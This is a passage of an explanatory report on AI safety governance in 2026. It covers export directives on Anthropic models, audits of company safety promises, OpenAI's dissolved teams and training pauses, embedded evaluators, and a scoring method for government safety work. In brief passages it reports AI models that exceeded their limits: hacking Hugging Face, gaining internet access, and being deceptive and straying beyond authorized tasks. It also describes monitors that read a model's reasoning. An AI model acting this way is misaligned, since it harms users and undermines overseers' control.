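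The FTC is investigating possible unfair or deceptive practices, so a dangerous model is not a violation in itself. Because a deception case needs a misleading claim or omission, a company that promised customers little may be less exposed than one that promised a lot. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first offense of this kind. It must first obtain an order and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. The result to watch for would be an order about how a company tests or contains its models. Anthropic has acknowledged that the investigation could change how it designs its models.

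### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order making federal review of new models voluntary, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to restrict two new models. It used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export license for something the general rules may allow. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a license before any foreign national anywhere could use Mythos or Fable, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

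According to public reports, another American company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and get working code for cyberattacks. On June 26, the department let some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos. It ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States Government adopted export control directive to suspend access*.

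The White House asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to users the government had approved, Semafor reported. OpenAI complied on June 26 and called the limit a short-term step. The request carried no stated penalty, but it came two weeks after the government had shown, in its dealings with Anthropic, that it could act without a company's consent.

Some observers count these acts as safety governance because of what they achieved. Officials restricted the models within days of learning of a specific danger, far faster than the European Commission has moved on the summer's hacks. Semafor wrote that the request to OpenAI cemented a shift from laissez-faire to intervention. Mayer Brown was skeptical of the legal reasoning but thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. On this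 view, taking a model offline does more than requiring a published framework.

Critics see the order as an exercise of discretion without rules. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government did not publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. The company's dispute with the Pentagon led some people to suspect that officials were singling it out. Commerce may have had a good reason to treat Anthropic differently, but outsiders could not check.

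The directive's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The department withdrew the directive 18 days after issuing it, so a court may never decide whether it was lawful.

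Export law is poorly suited to this danger because it sorts users by nationality. The letter left an American criminal free to use Fable but barred a Canadian security researcher. It protected the public from domestic misuse only because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones.

The letter counts as a binding duty under the six questions used for statutes, because it named a company, an act, two models and an enforcer, took effect at once, and carried export-law penalties. But it bound one developer for less than three weeks and left no duty for the next one. The government's testers had little part in the decision, and Transformer notes that nobody in the government or the companies is legally obliged to listen to them. It also reports that the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Officials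 with different priorities might have left the models alone or kept them offline for a year.

The episode is therefore strong evidence that the administration will restrict a frontier model when senior officials see a security threat, but weak evidence that the government will act on the next dangerous model, particularly if the danger is less familiar than hacking or the developer has better political connections. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how issuing such orders alongside a voluntary policy affects companies' compliance.

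Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a "transparent, fair, clear" process for using it, according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Commerce could move partway toward that without new legislation by publishing a technical threshold in an existing category of the export rules, as Mayer Brown suggests, so that every developer would know which models concern the government. Until it does, even a count of these interventions will be unreliable, because the department does not normally publish "is-informed" letters, and the public learned of this one only because Anthropic announced it.

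## Company safety promises checked against conduct

Regulators cannot enforce many of the safety promises AI companies have made. For example, no authority can fine OpenAI for giving a research team less computing power than it announced. But outsiders can compare a company's promises with what it did, and several groups have done so systematically.

### How a compliance audit works

A *compliance audit* breaks a promise into yes-or-no questions, so that two people checking the same company should reach the same result. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The seventh included promises to empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split those promises into four items, and the eight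 commitments into 30.

An auditor then has to decide what counts as proof. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for empowering its trust and safety team only if it identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. They accepted only what companies had published about themselves by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. A company that got a "no" may therefore have kept its word without publishing proof.

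Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent. The whole group discussed the other 117 until it settled on an answer.

Raw agreement overstates an audit's reliability, because two people guessing would also agree fairly often. About 53 percent of the final answers were "yes", and two scorers who each said "yes" at random at that rate would agree on about 50 percent of the items (0.53² + 0.47²). *Cohen's kappa*, a standard correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.51, which statisticians conventionally call moderate.

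About seven items per company are disputed, so small gaps between companies mean little. OpenAI beat Anthropic 25 items to 24, and one different decision could have produced a tie.

### The White House commitments

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 items, or 83 percent. Anthropic followed with 80 percent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. The average was 53 percent, and Apple came last with 13. Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff, while the others had more than 15 months to publish something.

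The lowest-scoring commitment was to protect model weights from theft. Eleven companies had published nothing that earned credit, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper gives 22.9 percent in one place, but only the lower figure fits the companies' individual scores.) Five of the 30 items defeated almost everyone:

| Item | Companies with public proof, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Helping citizens understand AI | None |
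| A program to detect insider threats to model weights | Anthropic |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Attacking their own models to look for every listed type of risk | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Empowering trust and safety teams | Google, Inflection |

Some high scores are no more informative than the low ones. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them got credit because they made no audio or image models. All 16 passed the item on joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it had partnered with child-protection groups, although they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of abuse there.

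The White House had created no way to monitor the promises, and the audit can't show whether they changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but might have done so anyway because these reports also advertise the models. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report six months after signing, stating what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it without the commitment.

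### Two other scorecards

An audit of this kind takes the promise as given, but *frontier safety frameworks*, the documents in which companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks, can also be judged on whether their promises are any good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve developers with risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from work by Campos and colleagues. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Hardly any framework gave a number for the risk the company would tolerate or a capability level at which it would pause development.

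The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) mixes the two questions. A panel of experts grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from current harms to information sharing. The institute campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and in 2023 called for a pause in training the largest models, so its choice of indicators reflects a view about which dangers matter.

The table compares the five best-known American developers. Its middle column comes from ratings published in July 2025 by SaferAI, a French nonprofit that Campos founded.

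| Company | White House commitments, evidence to 2024 | Risk management, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 22% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 18% | F |

All three rankings put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two, but they disagree about which is first and whether Google is ahead of Meta. The scores differ far more than the order. OpenAI kept 83 percent of one set of promises to the White House, by one standard of proof, and met a third of the criteria for managing risk well. These results are compatible because the White House had asked for much less than a nuclear regulator would. The agreement on order is weaker confirmation than it looks because all three groups relied heavily on the same published documents.

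Letter grades can exaggerate small changes in score. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the summer edition, but its numerical score only fell from 2.31 to 2.28. xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65, which is hard to attribute to rounding. Even the numerical scores aren't strictly comparable, because the summer edition has nine indicators of current harms and the winter edition has seven. No company in either edition got above a D+ on "existential safety", meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity as a whole.

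### What the scorecards can't see

Suppose two companies each keep 24 of 30 promises, but one publishes proof for 22 of them and the other for only 12. An auditor who relies on public documents will score them at 73 and 40 percent, though they behave equally well. The second company could double its score by publishing proof for the other 12 promises it kept, without changing its conduct. It may also have good reasons not to publish some of this proof, since a detailed account of how it guards its model weights would help a thief.

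The audit can also score a company too high. If a company confidently describes a safeguard that barely works, the auditor cannot tell and awards the point. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish, but they defend scoring only what companies publish as fairer than relying on whatever journalists happened to uncover. Under this rule, the audit would miss a broken promise that came to light only through a leak.

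An auditor can reduce the problem by recording "undisclosed" separately from "broken", so that readers can see how much of a low score is due to nondisclosure. A third difficulty is that compliance improves when a company deletes a promise it was likely to break. An auditor who compares conduct with the current promise therefore also needs to compare the current promise with the old one.

### OpenAI's mission and its dissolved teams

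For several years, OpenAI's nonprofit told the US tax authorities that its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". In its filing for 2024, which became public in late 2025, it dropped "safely" and gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. That wording nearly matches the company's 2018 charter, so OpenAI had been using both versions for years and kept the one without "safely". The same edit removed a phrase about being unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. Because OpenAI was restructuring to raise money from investors, that deletion is probably better evidence of the company's direction than the loss of "safely".

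The dissolved teams are better evidence if an observer checks where their people and computing power went. OpenAI's Superalignment team studied how to control AI much smarter than people. When its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, the company closed the team and spread the remaining members across other research groups. Leike, who had complained publicly that the team was struggling for computing power, went to Anthropic to do similar work.

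Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the 20 percent of computing power OpenAI had promised it, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. If those people were right, OpenAI retreated from its promise while the team still existed, and the team's closure only made that retreat visible. OpenAI has not published figures that would settle the question. An audit limited to company documents could not have recorded the shortfall.

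The 20 percent referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share would have fallen to 2 percent if the company's total computing power later grew tenfold.

Some alignment research continued at OpenAI after the team had gone. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint studies with OpenAI on training models not to scheme against their developers, on how models behave when they suspect they are being tested, and on models that put a grader's preferences ahead of the user's instructions. By the transfer test, the function survived but lost its dedicated budget and a leader with the standing to demand one.

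Two later closures were smaller. In October 2024, when Miles Brundage left, OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team he led, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. In February 2026, it disbanded the Mission Alignment team and called this routine reorganization. That team's six or seven members mostly explained the company's mission to staff and the public. Mission Alignment ran no research program comparable to Superalignment's, so a count of three closed safety teams would wrongly give the two equal weight.

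### Anthropic's weaker promise

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards as its models' abilities became more dangerous. The company promised to pause training if it could not put those safeguards in place. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the policy with a third version, which drops that original promise and separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to Time magazine, Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

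Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had been slower to act than the company had hoped in 2023. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, were probably beyond any single company. Anthropic also argued that if the most careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone while competitors carried on would not have helped anyone.

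Critics reply that a promise to stop is worth having only if the company keeps it when stopping would hurt its business. The new wording releases Anthropic from its promise in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told Time that the change was a sign that society was unprepared for the risks. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

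Anthropic retreated from the level it had promised, and its defense is mostly that the old promise was a mistake. Its conduct before and after February looks much the same from outside, since it had never announced a pause under the old policy, but it gave up a constraint on its future behavior.

Anthropic also took on new obligations. It now publishes a Risk Report every few months, with outside review in some cases. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the first report did not adequately support its argument that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed little catastrophic risk by automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Outsiders can now inspect more of the company's reasoning, but the new policy replaces a clear rule with one that depends on the company's own judgment of its position.

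A reader who followed only the scorecards would not know that this trade involved a loss. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest developers had weakened key commitments. Yet the institute raised its grade for Anthropic's safety framework from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026. The panel may have valued the new reports more than the lost promise.

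### Pauses and a shelved model

Stopping work is a more expensive way for a company to show commitment to safety than rewriting a policy, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. On August 18, after its models had hacked Hugging Face, it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that, under new rules accompanying the pause, automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior, and staff must stop the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitors rely partly on reading a model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect what the model is doing.

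According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023. Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented misbehavior that might require a pause. Outsiders could not check this claim, and it was hard to reconcile with the attacks Anthropic's model had carried out during testing.

OpenAI went further in its second pause, from September 20 to October 1, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company wrote that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

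The eleven-day pause took up about 3 percent of a year, a noticeable delay in a field where rivals release new models every few weeks. How much work OpenAI lost depends on whether its computers stood idle or ran something else, which the company hasn't said. The episode is also evidence of a failure, because the model got out about a month after OpenAI had announced tighter monitoring. An observer who counts pauses as a sign of safety would rank OpenAI above both a company that never needed to pause and one that had the same accident and carried on. Only the number and severity of accidents can distinguish the two companies that didn't pause, and companies mostly choose whether to reveal that information.

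On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

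OpenAI's decision not to ship GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a product on stated safety grounds. It isn't a pure test of principle, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny, with the Federal Trade Commission investigating and the Hugging Face attack still recent. A harder test would be a model that customers love but that is dangerous mainly to other people. Still, a company indifferent to its own alignment tests would probably have shipped the model with a few extra filters, so the decision should count as considerably stronger evidence than the wording of a tax filing.

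None of the scorecards includes it. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in 2024, and the latest safety index came out in July. The eight White House commitments and most frameworks don't specify when a company must abandon a model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which evaluators cannot learn by questioning the model.

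In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on September 12. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The two companies' published terms differ a good deal.

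| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training records and monitoring data; approved staff | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Company's control over reports | No veto, but some redactions | Redaction of confidential material, though not merely because it is unfavorable | Redaction of non-public material; no results on models used only internally |
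| Right to explain the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. It will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so findings about internal models will reach someone outside management even though the public won't see them.

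According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from having office gossip published as a finding, but it also slows the use of employees' hints that something is wrong, which are the most useful thing they can offer.

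Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessor groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

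The argument is partly about which baseline to use. Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's program a large advance on the testing of a year earlier, with outsiders examining training records and unreleased models, but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge of "employee-like access". A company that has made several promises can also choose which one to be judged by. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling its commitment under the White House accord, which calls only for an independent evaluator, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

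Anthropic kept closer to its word on access, but limits on publication still mattered. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much was withheld, but they have to trust METR's judgment about the contents.

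The access still revealed a discrepancy that an audit of public documents could not have found. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but it omitted important uncertainty about the figure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

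That review partly answers critics who had doubted that METR would contradict Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had argued in September that METR was too small, too close to the company and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to give up the audit. The November reports suggest that METR will publish unwelcome conclusions, but the objection about authority still stands, because Anthropic can end the arrangement and METR cannot make it change anything.

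Evaluators can also depend financially on the companies they evaluate. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the consulting firm would also evaluate its models, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture therefore has a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Until such funding exists, the companies will keep choosing who checks their promises and, in Accenture's case, paying them.

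## The indicators combined for the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union

In May 2026 the US center announced testing agreements with three more developers, and in June officials told it to stop publishing its reports. An overall verdict on this record requires deciding how much each change matters. Most people do this in their heads, so nobody else can tell which change most affected the verdict. Written scores show this, which makes the verdict easier to dispute.

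### A scoring procedure

The scores given here are an illustration of the method. They have no official standing, and another careful reader of the same evidence would change several of them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the dates and the baseline before looking at the evidence.
2. Score each indicator from −2 to +2 and write down the reason. A score of −2 means that a function ended or shrank by at least half, and −1 that it clearly shrank by less. Zero means that it stayed about the same, or that gains and losses roughly cancel out. A score of +1 means clear growth or a new power that officials have barely used, and +2 means that a function at least doubled or went from nothing to full operation.
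3. Apply the transfer test to each loss, and count only what no other body took up.
4. Mark what outsiders can't observe. A question mark replaces the score if there is too little evidence for one, and follows the score if the evidence is thin. Writing zero instead would wrongly assert that nothing changed.
5. Report the whole profile before any total.

Seven indicators apply to governments: mandate, money, staff, testing access, published results, binding duties and enforcement. A new name gets no score, because governments rename things whether or not they are retreating. Audits of company promises are left out because they measure companies.

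### Britain and the European Union

The baseline for both is the level in early February 2025, just before the British renaming, and the end date is early December 2026.

| Indicator | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 0: criminal misuse added, tests for bias excluded | 0: the AI Office kept its main tasks |
| Money | +1: £120 million more pledged | ?: spending on safety work not known |
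| Staff | +1: more than 100 technical staff, up from about 30 in mid-2024 | 0: more than 125 staff, near the planned 140 |
| Testing access | +1: tests continued, still by consent | +1: a new legal power to demand access, with no known use |
| Published results | +1: regular reports, some on new models | 0: no known evaluations of its own |
| Binding duties | 0: none then, none now | +2: duties on general-purpose models began |
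| Enforcement | Not applicable | +1: fining powers began, but officials have only sent requests for information |

The British score for money rests mainly on a recent promise. Ahead of the budget on October 28, 2026, the government said it would invest an additional £120 million ($161 million) in UK AISI and £100 million in a new AI biosecurity laboratory, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute's annual budget seems to be $80 million to $90 million, so the £120 million equals almost two years of funding, but the annual increase depends on how many years the government spreads it over. The pledge was also part of a package that HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented largely as a way to bring AI's benefits to every part of the country and help British AI companies grow. If later accounts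 show that the institute's spending doubled, the score should rise to +2.

The institute has continued to publish research under its new name, the AI Security Institute. It recently found that two leading Chinese models with downloadable weights matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Its researchers also published a study in *Science* on how AI models persuade people, a subject well outside a narrow reading of "security".

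Britain has done much less about legal duties. On October 12, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced protective measures. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) described them as including changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. Planned legislation scores nothing until Parliament passes it. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as on a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. That fits a profile with gains only in money, people and research, not in law.

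Britain and the EU each score +4, but for nearly opposite reasons, so the totals alone make their positions look more alike than they are. Britain has an active testing body but places no duties on frontier developers. The EU has duties and powers but has not yet shown that it can test a model itself.

The EU's total also depends heavily on the baseline. In February 2025 the AI Act already scheduled the duties on general-purpose models to start in August 2025 and the fining powers a year later. Measured against that schedule, on-time delivery scores 0. The delay to the high-risk rules and the small shortfall in staff each score −1, so the total falls from +4 to −2. Britain's score for binding duties falls from 0 to −2 when measured against its promise of a frontier AI law.

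### The United States in three periods

American policy changed direction too often for each indicator to have a single score, so each period below has its own baseline, the level on the day before the period began. State laws count toward binding duties because the transfer test covers successors at other levels of government.

| Indicator | January 20 to June 2, 2025 | June 3, 2025 to June 1, 2026 | June 2 to early December 2026 |
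|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 0: the institute kept its task list | −1: work on authenticating AI content dropped | 0: same tasks, with "SI" for "AI" |
| Money | 0: no known change | 0: regular funding about flat | 0: a stopgap law holds funding near last year's level |
| Staff | −1: the director left, though officials dismissed no technical staff | 0: one director lasted four days, another took over | −1: no permanent head since July, some departures |
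| Testing access | 0: agreements with two developers stayed in place | +2: agreements with five developers | +1?: NSA-led testing added, extent secret |
| Published results | ?: the period is too short to judge | +1: reports on Chinese models | −2: one known report and one joint benchmark |
| Binding duties | −2: federal reporting duty revoked | +2: California's law took effect | 0: nothing new in force yet |
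| Enforcement | Not applicable | 0: no public cases | +1: an 18-day export order and consumer-protection subpoenas |

Scores from different periods can't be added together. The −2 for duties in early 2025 and the +2 a year later don't cancel out, because California took over only part of the lost federal duty.

Testing access in the third period is the hardest cell to score. There is some evidence that the center's own testing mattered more than before. Johnson wrote in July that the White House had elevated the center's work as a key means of deciding which models were a step change in dangerous abilities. Mitchell reported that when the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models, Anthropic said the center's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This statement is good evidence that the tests took place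 but weaker evidence of their results, because it comes from the company whose product was tested and the center published no report to check it against.

Even less is known about the NSA's classified process. Protect Democracy sued the government for documents about the testing framework, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the White House cyber office had still declined to produce key documents. The score of +1 therefore depends on the NSA having tested at least some models, which is likely but unconfirmed.

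### Two weightings, two verdicts

A total requires weights, and reasonable people would choose different ones. Suppose one analyst thinks governments prevent disasters mainly by finding dangerous flaws before release, whether or not the public hears about them. This analyst gives testing access 40 percent of the weight and each of the other six indicators 10 percent. A second analyst thinks that officials can ignore a secret finding and that a later government can end a voluntary program, so this analyst gives published results and binding duties 25 percent each and the other five indicators 10 percent each.

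For the United States after June 2026, leaving out the indicators that score zero, the first analyst calculates:

(0.4 × 1) + (0.1 × −1) + (0.1 × −2) + (0.1 × 1) = +0.2

The four terms are testing access, staff, published results and enforcement. The second analyst uses the same scores in the same order:

(0.1 × 1) + (0.1 × −1) + (0.25 × −2) + (0.1 × 1) = −0.4

Although the two agree on every fact and score, the first concludes that the government's safety work has grown slightly since June, and the second concludes that it has retreated.

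The next table shows the same calculation for all five cases, on the same scale from −2 to +2. The calculation leaves out cells without a score and divides by the remaining weight.

| Case | Equal weights | Testing access favored | Results and duties favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +0.67 | +0.78 | +0.61 |
| European Union | +0.67 | +0.78 | +0.78 |
| United States, January to June 2025 | −0.60 | −0.38 | −0.92 |
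| United States, June 2025 to June 2026 | +0.57 | +1.00 | +0.85 |
| United States, since June 2026 | −0.14 | +0.20 | −0.40 |

Only the last verdict depends on the weights. Filling in the unscored cells wouldn't change the other verdicts either. If the EU's unknown spending were scored −2, the lowest possible, the EU's result would still be +0.50 under both analysts' weights. If the missing American score for published results in early 2025 were +2, the American result for that period would still be −0.11.

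Since June 2026, the favorable American verdict has been more fragile than the unfavorable one. If the NSA's process has added nothing, testing access scores 0 and the first analyst's result falls from +0.2 to −0.2. The second analyst's result stays negative whatever the NSA has done, since even a +2 for testing access would raise it only to −0.3.

Two of the scores behind the unfavorable verdict are also open to dispute. The center published findings on American models only occasionally before June, so a critic could argue for −1 on published results. Illinois passed its frontier AI law in July, and a critic who counts enacted duties that have not yet taken effect could score binding duties at +1. Either change alone would bring the second analyst's score to −0.15, and both together would bring it to +0.10.

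The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. A difference between +0.67 and +0.78 means nothing, and even a change of sign is mainly a reason to check which cell in the table caused it.

### False alarms and missed alarms

These profiles can also be compared with what people feared at the time. The comparison can reveal false alarms, where people worried about a new name while the work behind it continued or grew, and missed alarms, where a real loss occurred under an unchanged name.

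The alarm over the British renaming was mostly unfounded. Critics were right that the institute would no longer test for bias, but fears for its other work proved wrong. The alarm over the American renaming of June 2025 was more clearly unfounded. Axios reported in May 2026 that the center had kept testing, though people had expected it to turn from safety to accelerating AI. By then the center had agreements with five developers, up from two.

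The center's third name, in September 2026, came from the government-wide switch to "super intelligence". *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that an internal cable applied the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but preserved legal language and historical records. Diplomats and model testers received much the same instruction, so the new name was no cause for alarm about the center, though there were better reasons to worry, such as its lack of a director.

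Observers had also raised a false alarm in February 2025, when NIST was planning mass dismissals. The head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned in Fortune against "eliminating the AI Safety Institute", but the institute survived and kept its testers. Her warning was reasonable at the time and may have helped, since public protest can prevent the loss it predicts and then look mistaken afterward.

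The missed alarms are less familiar:

- OpenAI's Superalignment team kept its name for ten months while, according to people familiar with it, the company withheld most of the computing power it had promised.
- New York's RAISE Act kept its title in March 2026 when legislators cut its maximum penalties by 90 percent.
- Britain's promised frontier AI bill never appeared, so there was no date on which anyone could have sounded an alarm.
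- The US center was still called CAISI when officials stopped its public reports in June 2026.

The last of these was only partly missed. The Wall Street Journal reported the order within days, and Senator Budd objected the same month. But the Associated Press, in the story carried by ABC News, reported that questions from Congress began in August.

An observer who treated every new name, and nothing else, as a sign of substantive retreat would have been wrong about the British institute and both American renamings, and would have missed everything on the list. These cases were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. For that, a researcher would need a list of all safety bodies and commitments, including the many that kept both their names and their work.

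### What the dispute over democracy adds

Political scientists similarly disagree about whether democracy is declining worldwide. Two well-known sets of ratings, by the advocacy organization Freedom House and the research project V-Dem, depend heavily on experts' judgments about questions such as whether an election was free and fair. Both show a modest decline over the past decade.

Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked instead at facts that need little judgment and found hardly any decline. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. Leaders reached a term limit in 234 cases between 2000 and 2018. They seriously tried to evade it in 60 of those cases, and such attempts did not become more common. Evidence on the press was mixed, since the number of journalists in jail rose while the number murdered fell.

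Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap between expert ratings and these facts. The experts may share a bias that changes over time. In that case, the change in the average rating equals the real change in democracy plus the change in the shared bias. For example, if the news carries more stories about democratic decline, all the experts may become gloomier, and averaging their ratings won't remove the effect. Alternatively, leaders may have switched from blatant violations to subtle ones that experts notice and simple counts miss. Little and Meng doubt that this explains everything, because leaders who had become good at subtle manipulation should be winning more elections, and they are not.

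Their critics had several answers. Gorokhovskaia, in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, replied for Freedom House that Little and Meng rely on what is easier to observe. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* found that experts who took part in surveys more often, or who spoke out about American democracy on Twitter, were no more pessimistic than other experts. This suggests that activists among the experts don't skew the scores, but it can't rule out a bias that all the experts share. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, developed a method that maps observable facts onto expert scores. They reported a decline small enough to fall within the margin of error.

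Little and Meng accepted in their reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, that they might have found substantial backsliding if they had collected more data on matters such as civil liberties. They also pointed out that none of the critics disputed their finding about elections.

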